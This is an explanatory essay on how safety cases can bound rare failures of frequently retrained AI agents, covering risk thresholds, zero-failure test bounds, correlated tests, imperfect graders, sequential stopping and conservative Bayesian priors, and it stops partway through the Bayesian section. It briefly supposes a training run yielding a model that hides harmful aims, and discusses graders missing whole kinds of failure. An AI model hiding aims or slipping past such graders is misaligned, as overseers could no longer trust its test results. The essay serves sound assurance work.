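# How safety cases bound rare failures of AI systems whose behaviour changes with each training run

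## What does a safety case claim when it says a failure is rare enough?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites write safety cases to obtain a licence, and makers of self-driving cars write them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a reaction against design rules, which companies had followed to show that their products were safe. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies little reason to examine whether the whole system was safe. Safety cases required developers to examine the whole system and explain why it was safe enough.

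Researchers, governments and AI companies have since proposed safety cases for the most capable AI systems. The argument is harder to make for these systems because serious failures ought to be rare, and rare failures seldom turn up in tests. Developers also retrain their systems often, and a retrained system may not behave like the one they tested.

### The parts of a safety case

The objective of a safety case is the safety requirement that the developer says the system meets. Its argument is a hierarchy of claims that imply the objective if they are all true. Evidence, such as test results or an outside review, supports the lowest claims, and the scope specifies the system and conditions to which the argument applies. In Buhl and colleagues' account, a reviewer presumes the system unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. They also insist that the objective be about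 outcomes. "We ran the best available tests" describes a process, and the developer still has to explain why passing those tests makes harm unlikely enough.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer rather than only answering questions, completes one million office and software tasks a day for business customers. Its developer claims that it fails seriously at most once per million tasks. The developer defines a serious failure as any task in which the agent permanently destroys or leaks a customer's data without permission. At the claimed limit, the agent would have about one serious failure a day on average, or 365 a year. If the failures are independent, about 37% of days would have none and about 8% would have three or more.

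A small claim tree for this agent might look like this:

- **Objective:** in its stated deployment, version 1 of the agent fails seriously at most once per million tasks (95% confidence).
  - **Claim 1:** the definition of serious failure covers the harms that matter. *Evidence:* a study of how the agent could hurt customers.
  - **Claim 2:** on tasks that resemble real use, the failure rate is below the limit. *Evidence:* test results.
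  - **Claim 3:** customers use the agent in the way the tests assumed. *Evidence:* usage records.
  - **Claim 4:** the model that customers use is the model that the developer tested. *Evidence:* a digital fingerprint of the model file.

A real case has many more branches. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends drawing safety cases in goal structuring notation, a type of flow chart that engineers use in other industries. It adds that a developer may attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

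Retraining makes claim 4 false, even though the claim looks trivial. An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers. A training run is one execution of the procedure that sets them. A computer gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its output is from what the developer wants, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a vast number of times. Chance affects, for instance, the starting weights, the order of the examples and the outputs that the model tries. So even the same procedure on the same data will usually produce somewhat different weights, and in practice developers change the data and the procedure as well. Each run therefore produces a new version, while the test results under claim 2 come from the old one. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their own sketch of a safety case. They list the training process in the scope, add a buffer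 for later improvements, including some further training, and call for a new safety case once the buffer is used up.

### What the claim has to specify

The claim that a failure happens "at most once per million tasks" is shorthand. The full claim must define the event and specify a unit, an operating profile, a rate and a confidence level. Leaving out any of these changes what the developer has promised.

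A safety case has to define the event precisely enough that two people reading the same log would count the same number. Suppose the agent attempts to leak data in ten of every million tasks, and a filter blocks nine of the ten attempts. If the developer counts completed leaks, the rate is one in a million, which just meets the claimed limit. If the developer counts attempts, the rate is ten times the limit. Either count is defensible, but a developer who leaves the event undefined can choose the lower one after seeing the results.

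The unit in a claim is easy to overlook. If an average task takes the agent fifty steps, "one failure per million steps" allows fifty times as many failures as "one failure per million tasks", though the two sound alike. A customer may care instead about the chance of any serious failure in a year. If the agent fails once per million tasks, the most the second claim allows, a firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a day has about a 31% chance of at least one serious failure within a year. Managers who are told "one in a million" probably don't expect a risk that high.

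The operating profile is the mix of tasks, users and conditions that a system meets in real use. For example, 99% of the agent's tasks might be routine, with one serious failure per ten million tasks, while the other 1% give it administrator rights, with one serious failure per 20,000. The overall rate would then be about 0.6 per million, and the claim would be true. If administrator tasks grew to 5% of the total, the rate would rise to about 2.6 per million and the claim would be false, even though the model had not changed.

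That leaves the rate and the confidence, which people often confuse. The rate is how often the agent fails, and the confidence is how sure the evidence allows anyone to be that this rate is below the stated bound. Without a stated confidence, a reader can't tell whether "the failure rate is below one in a million" rests on ten million failure-free test tasks or on ten thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat confidence as a subjective probability, so someone who is 95% confident that the engineering has worked accepts a 5% chance that the system still contains faults.

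The 5% chance that a claim is wrong can contribute more to expected harm than the claimed failure rate does. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the agent fails at most once per million tasks, but concedes that otherwise it might fail once per 10,000. At a million tasks a day, customers should expect up to about six serious failures a day on average, five of them from the case the developer thinks unlikely. A claim of "one in a million with 95% confidence" is therefore a poor guide to expected harm unless the developer also states how high the failure rate could be if the claim is wrong.

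Some claims also need a time limit. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as showing that the probability of a catastrophe stays below a threshold (0.1% is their example) during a "deployment window", after which regulators would have to reassess the risk.

### Where acceptable rates come from

The developer still has to choose which rate to aim for. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk. Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looks at how regulators outside AI choose one. Some regulators look at risks people already take, such as driving. A few, mainly in shipping, systematically weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied figures from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year.

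Agreement is much weaker for accidents that kill many people at once. For an event with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable rates ranging from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, a factor of 100,000. An acceptable rate is therefore partly a social choice, and a safety case has to defend that choice or name the authority that made it.

The best-known figure comes from commercial aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this figure to the official requirement that no such failure should be expected during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Aircraft of a modern type make something like 100 million to one billion flights in total, at about 90 minutes each, so they fly for up to roughly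 a billion hours. The rate follows from that total and from the decision to aim for no such failures at all.

The same reasoning is awkward to apply to cars. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars, even though American roads see a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. They cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there cause about ten times as many. They conclude that self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers.

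Engineers use the standard IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, such as the shutdown system of a chemical plant. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each with a band of tolerable failure rates that depends on how often the function has to act.

| Safety integrity level | Acts at most once a year: probability of failure per demand | Acts more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
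|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns show how much hangs on the unit. One failure per million tasks, read as a probability per demand, is better than the strictest band. But the agent acts constantly, so the hourly column is the relevant one, and one failure a day is about 0.04 per hour. Even if the developer spreads the work over 1,000 copies of the agent and counts the hours of each copy separately, the rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls short of level 1. (The comparison is loose, because the standard concerns functions that protect people from physical danger, and a leaked file is usually a lesser harm.)

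British practice also requires operators to keep reducing some risks that already meet a numerical limit. Under the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, a regulator sets an upper limit above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower limit below which it is broadly acceptable. In the British nuclear industry, the limits for a member of the public's risk of death are one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant per year. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If the same rule applied to the agent, meeting a target of one in a million might not be enough. If a confirmation step before every deletion would halve the failures at little cost, the developer would have to add it. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find ALARP vague and say it can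 stifle innovation.

### Proposed limits for AI

No comparable figure has official standing for AI, but some researchers have suggested figures. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They offer this only as an illustration. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that claims about existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) might call for a rate such as 10⁻¹², but they say all such figures are speculative. Clymer and colleagues give no fixed scale but want the acceptable probability to be lower for worse outcomes.

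The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a different kind of limit, which caps the total existential risk an AI company creates over its lifetime at 0.25%. He guesses that a company within this limit could proceed without further delay and still be roughly within ordinary moral views, given that AI might have saved lives during the delay. He has some sympathy for a higher figure, such as 1%. He also concedes that a limit for each company makes little sense if there are many companies, and would prefer one risk budget for the entire industry.

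A lifetime budget can be turned into a rate per task, though only with strong assumptions. Suppose that the company operates for ten years, that it runs nothing but the agent at a steady one million tasks a day, that all of its existential risk arises from those tasks (and none from, say, theft of the model), and that every task carries the same small, independent risk. Ten years amount to 3.65 billion tasks. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe per task, the budget requires

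1 − (1 − *p*)^3,650,000,000 ≤ 0.0025,

which gives a *p* of about 7 × 10⁻¹³, or one catastrophe in roughly 1.5 trillion tasks. That is more than a million times stricter than the agent's limit for serious failures. The two limits can still hold together. At one serious failure per million tasks, the agent would fail seriously 3,650 times in ten years, and the budget would survive if fewer than about one in 1.5 million of those failures grew into a catastrophe.

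The assumption that tasks are independent is the weakest. If a training run produced a model that was hiding harmful aims, the danger would be present in every task, and it would make more sense to divide the risk budget among versions. A company that releases a new version every three months would release forty in ten years, so each could carry a risk of about one in 16,000. That limit looks far more lenient than one in 1.5 trillion per task, but it may be harder to show, because even a million successful tasks by one version are evidence about only one training run.

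Other fields routinely split a risk budget between dangers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues conclude from this that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. A developer who writes separate safety cases for data leaks, fraud and sabotage, and allows a risk of one in a million in each, has in effect allowed a total risk of three in a million.

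### Do numerical targets suit AI at all?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, think that AI regulation cannot work without numerical limits on acceptable risk. The European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention all expect developers to show that risky systems are safe, but Levy and Perl argue that none of them specifies acceptable risk in numbers. They want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. Engineers would then test whether a system meets it. This has the advantage of separating the value judgement about how much risk to accept from the measurement of a system's risk.

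Existing AI policies show the problems with not setting a numerical limit on risk. Companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that "meaningful uplift", a phrase such policies use for help with biological weapons, identifies the right worry but is too loose to enforce consistently. One developer defines severe harm quite exactly, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the developer at 10% on this point. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely accepted criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable, and sets out what a move to quantitative models would require.

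The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough to compare them with a target. Koessler and colleagues support risk thresholds but concede most of this objection. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. They still see value in setting the limit beforehand, because a company that sees its risk estimate first will be tempted to call it acceptable. They propose using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and using risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them.

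*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), however, warns that a single score can leave out the uncertainty behind it and create a false sense of precision, and that some harms, such as discrimination, cannot be clearly estimated at all. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability yields an unbounded risk. A developer can avoid the multiplication by setting a limit on probability alone, as Greenblatt does, but then has to defend the limit on other grounds.

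Much of this disagreement shrinks once the kind of harm is specified. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for misuse of AI, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. The invented agent's failures, by contrast, can be counted. It completes a million tasks a day, so if its logs are reliable, a few weeks of use will show whether the claimed rate was roughly right. There seems to be no good reason to withhold a number for a harm like that. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a number isn't a measurement, but it can still serve as a budget that the safety case's argument must stay within.

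Ziosi and colleagues also question whether safety cases, which engineers developed for mature technology, suit systems that change as fast as AI does. A numerical target helps here because the definition of a serious failure, the operating profile and the acceptable rate all belong to the deployment, so the developer of the agent can keep them when version 2 replaces version 1. Levy and Perl build their scheme around this reuse. A new test against the same failure probability and range of inputs either confirms the earlier certificate or defeats it.

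## How far can counting failures in tests go?

The most direct evidence about a failure rate is a count of failures in tests. The developer gives the agent a large number of test tasks, counts the serious failures, and works out which failure rates would make that count implausible. This method doesn't require knowing why the agent fails or how its weights produce its behaviour.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use (a later section drops this assumption), that their outcomes are independent of one another, that someone notices every failure, and that the developer fixed the number of tests in advance.

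### The zero-failure bound

Let *p* be the agent's failure rate per task. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tests in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −2.996. After 300 clean tests the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. To claim at most one serious failure per million tasks, the agent's developer needs about 3.0 million clean tests. For 99% confidence, the developer would need 4.6 million.

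If one test fails, the developer has to find the rate at which *one or no* failures would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05.

For a rate of one in a million, *n* is now about 4.74 million. A single failure therefore increases the testing needed by more than half, provided the developer planned the larger test from the start.

The 95% means that an agent that fails more than once per million tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. Bloomfield and Rushby instead use "confidence" to mean a degree of belief, which also depends on what the assessor thought before the test.

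An agent that only just meets its target, at one failure per million tasks, has a 5% chance of passing this test by completing 3 million tasks without a failure. At half that failure rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth it is 74%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the agent would have to fail only about once in 58 million tasks. A developer whose agent meets the target by only a small margin should therefore plan a longer test that allows some failures.

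An agent whose failure rate is right at the limit would fail three times on average in three million tasks, which is three days of business for this agent. The same rule makes testing for rarer harms look hopeless. Under the lifetime budget in the previous section, a company may create a 0.25% existential risk in ten years. A test with no failures would have to cover about 1,200 times those ten years of work, or 12,000 years at a million tasks a day.

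### The classic limits

Software engineers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers began to rely on computers whose failure could bring down a plane. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees *t*₀ hours without failure, should put the chance of a further *t* hours without failure at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore one half. For the median time to the next failure to be a billion hours, the assessor would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years.

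According to the formula, if the agent completes 3 million tests without a failure, an assessor with no other evidence should expect a 75% chance that its first day in use will be free of failures and a 50% chance that its first three days will be.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

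They also considered whether developers could do better by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take some 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and its removal helps less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. This warning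 applies strongly to AI systems, which developers usually repair with more training.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to that rate and found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

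Other questions take far longer to answer. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all. For comparison, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone.

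The RAND figures for less severe events are much more encouraging. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. The agent's target of one failure per million tasks is close to the injury rate per mile, so counting failures can verify it too. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that the RAND calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage, although no company would build one without precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile. The next section examines how much testing such confidence can save.

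AI developers can also copy a model at almost no cost, an advantage that aircraft makers lacked. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing covers as many inputs as about a million years of use. They doubted this would help much in practice, partly because someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

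In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that how low a failure rate testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. They reject the common reading that the 1993 paper set a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest integrity level but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test itself, such as whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

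### When tests resemble each other

Hardly any developer can invent 3 million separate situations. It is much easier to write 30,000 scenarios and produce 100 variants of each, with different names, file types and wording. But an agent that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too, so the second variant adds less evidence than the first.

Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. Suppose each test outcome has variance *v*, and any two variants of the same scenario have correlation *ρ*. The total number of failures among *m* variants then has variance

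*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρv* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, which measures how much more the count varies than it would if the tests were independent. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 3 million clean tests are then equivalent to about 275,000 independent ones, which support a claim of at most 11 failures per million tasks. To recover the original claim with the same mix, the developer would need almost 33 million tests.

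A correlation of 0.1 is strong for rare failures. If the agent fails on one variant, it has about a 10% chance of failing on any other variant of the same scenario, compared with an overall rate of one in a million. One failure therefore implies about ten more, on average, among the other 99 variants. Because failures come in clumps of about eleven, the clumps are about eleven times rarer than independent failures would be at the same overall rate, and a clean run is correspondingly easier to get by luck.

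The correction is cautious when no test fails. For a given small failure rate and correlation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the chance of a scenario revealing at least one failure can't fall much below 1/10.9 of what 100 independent tests would give, but it can be higher. If the agent's failure probability varies between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a common choice, the 3 million tests provide as much evidence as about 690,000 independent ones. The main problem is that the developer can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures. Milder, more frequent errors might give a rough estimate if they cluster in the same way.

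Salako and Zhao have studied what an assessor should conclude when the correlation is unknown. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), they consider tests in a sequence. Each test fails with probability *x*, and a test that follows a failure fails with probability *λ*. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent, and if it is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. The chance of *n* clean tests is

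(1 − *x*)[1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*)]^(*n*−1).

When *λ* = 1, the square bracket equals 1, and the chance of a clean run is 1 − *x*, however long the run is. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands could therefore have a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing every test.

Salako and Zhao ask the assessor to state how probable the various failure rates are and how likely it is that the tests are positively or negatively correlated, rather than to pick a value of *λ*. Their theorem then finds the least favourable way of combining these beliefs. This is an example of conservative Bayesian inference, which the next section explains. They applied the theorem to the protection system of a nuclear plant with a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, for three assessors who each gave a 5% chance to positive correlation and 5% to negative.

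In all three cases, worst-case confidence rose as failure-free tests accumulated, then peaked and fell towards zero. It provably must fall eventually if the assessor gives positive correlation any probability above zero. Doubt about negative correlation made no visible difference, because a system whose failures are spread out would be unlikely to pass every test.

A simplified version with the agent shows how good results can undermine confidence. Suppose that before testing the developer believes:

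- with 90% probability, the agent fails once per ten million tasks and the tests are independent;
- with 5% probability, it fails once per 100,000 tasks and the tests are independent;
- with 5% probability, it fails once per 100,000 tasks, but the tests are so alike that a clean first test guarantees that the rest are clean.

Confidence that the agent meets its target starts at 90%. It rises to about 94% after 500,000 clean tests, because the second possibility has become very unlikely, then falls to 93% after 3 million and 47% after 30 million. By then even the good agent would probably have failed at least once, so the absence of failures is evidence for the third possibility. Confidence never reaches 95%, because clean tests can't count against the third possibility.

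This result depends on the assessor assigning zero probability to the system being perfect. In preliminary results from Salako and Zhao, an assessor with some confidence that the software has no faults comes much closer to the usual calculation. Such confidence may help with a small protection program, but it would be hard to defend for an agent that handles open-ended requests.

Their follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), extends the analysis to tests with failures and to self-driving cars. It finds that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that unless an assessor has enough confidence before testing starts, good results will eventually lower it. Each further failure greatly increases the testing required, but in some cases testing with a few failures gives more confidence than testing with none. This makes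 sense because, in the model above, a failure can't be followed by a success if *λ* is 1. An isolated failure therefore proves that the tests are not all repeating the same result.

Developers do better to test new scenarios before adding variants of existing ones. Salako and Zhao list corrupted internal state after a first failure as one reason failures cluster, so it also helps to reset the agent's memory and files between tests.

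### When the grader misses failures

Somebody or something has to decide whether each test was clean. With 3 million tests this is usually a program or another AI model, called a *grader*. If the grader catches 80% of serious failures, the rate of *observed* failures is 0.8*p*, and the developer has to solve

(1 − 0.8*p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If the grader catches 80% of failures, the required number of clean tests rises modestly, from 3 million to 3.75 million (3 million divided by 0.8). Even a grader that catches half of the failures would only double the original 3 million.

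The difficult part is justifying the 80% detection rate. The developer could plant 100 known failures among the test records and count how many the grader finds. If it finds 80, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 72% (at 95% confidence), which raises the number of tests required to over 4.1 million. The two 5% allowances for error also add up, so the combined claim has only 90% confidence.

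Planted failures may also differ from the agent's own. Suppose the grader detects every deleted file but misses every leak of customer data through an outgoing web request. If 80% of the planted failures are deletions and the rest are leaks, the grader's measured detection rate is 80%. But if the agent's real failures are all leaks, the grader catches none of them, and 3.75 million clean records are no evidence about leaks. The detection rate depends on the mix of failures, which may change when the agent is retrained. The developer should at least measure the detection rate separately for each kind of failure and use the lowest figure.

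Graders also report failures that did not happen. If a grader does this on one clean task in 10,000, then 3 million tests produce about 300 false alarms. People have to review every reported failure, and if a tired reviewer dismisses a real one as another false alarm, the test misses a failure it was meant to detect.

### Stopping when the results look good

To claim the same bound, a developer needs 3 million tests if none fail, 4.74 million if one fails, 6.30 million if two fail and 7.75 million if three fail. These numbers are correct if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance, but not if the developer plans 3 million tests and extends the run after each failure.

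Using the four stages one after another gives a bad agent several chances to pass. An agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at the first stage, but a 7.6% chance of passing by the second and a 10.8% chance by the fourth. If the developer can keep extending the test forever, that agent is certain to pass eventually.

A developer might do the same thing by retraining, abandoning each version that fails its test and starting the count again from zero with a new one. If ten successive versions each have a failure rate at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would accept its 95% confidence without question. A safety case should therefore report how many versions the developer tested, including those that failed.

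The developer can remain free to stop testing at any time by using a *sequential* test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. One such test, based on the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, compares the hypothesis that the agent fails once per million tasks with the hypothesis that it fails once per ten million.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each clean task, multiply the score by 1.0000009, which is how much more likely a clean task is under the better rate.
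3. After each failure, divide the score by 10, because a failure is ten times less likely under the better rate.
4. Stop and accept the claim as soon as the score reaches 20.

If the agent's true rate is exactly one in a million, the gains and losses balance and the average score stays at 1. If the rate is higher, the average falls. A score that averages at most 1 and never goes below zero can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. So the chance of ever accepting an agent at or above the limit is at most 5%, no matter how often the developer checks the score.

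| Failures seen | Clean-test plan with length fixed in advance | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million tests | 3.33 million tests |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 5.89 million |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 8.45 million |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 11.00 million |

If no failures occur, keeping the option to stop requires 11% more tests. The developer must choose the better failure rate (here one in ten million) before testing begins.

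In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released optstop, a tool that also determines when to stop testing, though for a different purpose. Evaluators usually run every item of a test the same number of times, even after the score has settled. Optstop tracks the *credible interval*, the range that probably contains the true score given the results so far. Pilditch (2026) explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that the tool ends testing when the 97% interval is narrower than a width the user sets, or when further runs hardly narrow it. He tested it in nine settings with about 2,000 planned runs each and a width of five percentage points. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

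Pilditch recognises that stopping early is most dangerous when the event is rare. If the estimated score is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so with his parameters the real width has to fall below one percentage point before testing can stop. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but he tested it separately.

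Even the stricter rule is far too loose for the agent. In a simple Bayesian model with a flat prior (optstop's own model is more elaborate), about 420 clean tests would narrow the interval to one percentage point. The zero-failure bound would then be about 7,000 failures per million tasks. A user could demand a much narrower interval, but a credible interval also depends on a prior, and optstop doesn't promise the fixed 5% error rate of the sequential test above. Optstop is better suited to saving money on ordinary capability evaluations, and evaluators could spend the savings on testing for rare failures. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) suggests that evaluators first apply the tool to a completed evaluation, then use a "shadow mode" that completes every run and only reports what it would have saved, and only then let it stop runs.

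### What millions of agent tasks cost

For short tasks, the basic test is affordable. The 3 million tests use as much computing as the agent uses in three days of business. If the developer releases a new version every three months, that is about 3% of the computing the agent uses between releases. At ten cents per task, testing each version would cost $300,000.

Counting failures becomes expensive and slow when tasks are long. Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars in computing, and AISI reports that some evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At $200 per task, 3 million tests cost $600 million. If each task takes an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent need 125 days to finish, and the developer would already have released the next version by then.

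With the corrections, if variants of a scenario fail together and the grader misses the same mistake in every variant, the developer needs about 14 times as many tests (10.9/0.8), or about 41 million. Running that many short tasks would cost $4 million and take 41 days of normal computing, which is still conceivable. Running that many $200 tasks would cost about $8 billion. These figures exclude the cost of building the test environments, each of which must contain realistic customer data that the agent could destroy or leak without hurting anyone.

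The developer would have to pay these sums again for every new version, unless it can justify carrying over some of the old evidence.

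## Can earlier evidence reduce the testing needed?

A developer already knows something about the agent before running the final test. Staff may have used the agent for months, and engineers may have put a permission check between it and customers' files. The zero-failure bound doesn't account for any of this.

Bayesian inference can take earlier evidence into account. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. This distribution is the *prior*. The assessor then multiplies each rate's probability by the chance of getting the observed test results at that rate, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The confidence that the system meets its target failure rate is the total probability, in the new distribution, of all rates at or below the target.

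### How a prior can assume the conclusion

A complete prior gives a probability to every range of failure rates, including ranges for which there is no evidence. This does little harm if the tests produce many failures, because the data soon outweigh the prior, but if they produce none, the shape of the prior can decide the result.

An assessor who wants to be neutral might treat each factor of ten between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 as equally likely to contain the agent's failure rate. The agent then has a 40% chance of meeting its target of one in a million before any testing, and an 83% chance after 100,000 clean tests. If a second assessor starts the scale at 10⁻²⁰ instead, the same tests give 95% confidence. The difference between 83% and 95% comes entirely from allowing for failure rates below 10⁻¹⁰, which no feasible test could tell apart. Under the zero-failure bound, the same tests give less than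 10% confidence that the agent meets the target.

Experts rarely have a complete prior distribution. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that it is hard to get even one or two points of such a distribution from them. The paper introduced the idea behind *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify. Many priors will fit those beliefs, and the assessor must use the one least favourable to the claim.

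### Finding the least favourable prior

In the simplest case, the assessor claims only that the failure rate is at most *ε* with probability *θ*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call *ε* the engineering goal, meaning the rate the developers tried to achieve. It is usually well below the target *p* that they have to demonstrate.

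After *n* clean tests, confidence in the target is *A*/(*A* + *B*). *A* is the probability that the agent meets the target and passes every test, and *B* is the probability that it misses the target and still passes every test. The least favourable prior makes *A* as small as possible and *B* as large as possible:

1. The probability *θ* has to lie somewhere between 0 and *ε*. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run, so *A* is smallest if all of *θ* lies at *ε*.
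2. The remaining 1 − *θ* could lie between *ε* and *p*, but there it would support the claim. It therefore goes above *p*.
3. An agent far above the target would probably fail during the test, so clean results would soon rule it out. *B* is largest if the remaining probability lies just above *p*.

This gives

confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Any other prior that fits the assessor's stated belief gives at least as much confidence as this two-value prior, so the result is safe to use whatever the assessor's full beliefs are. The assessor doesn't have to believe that the agent's failure rate takes one of these two values.

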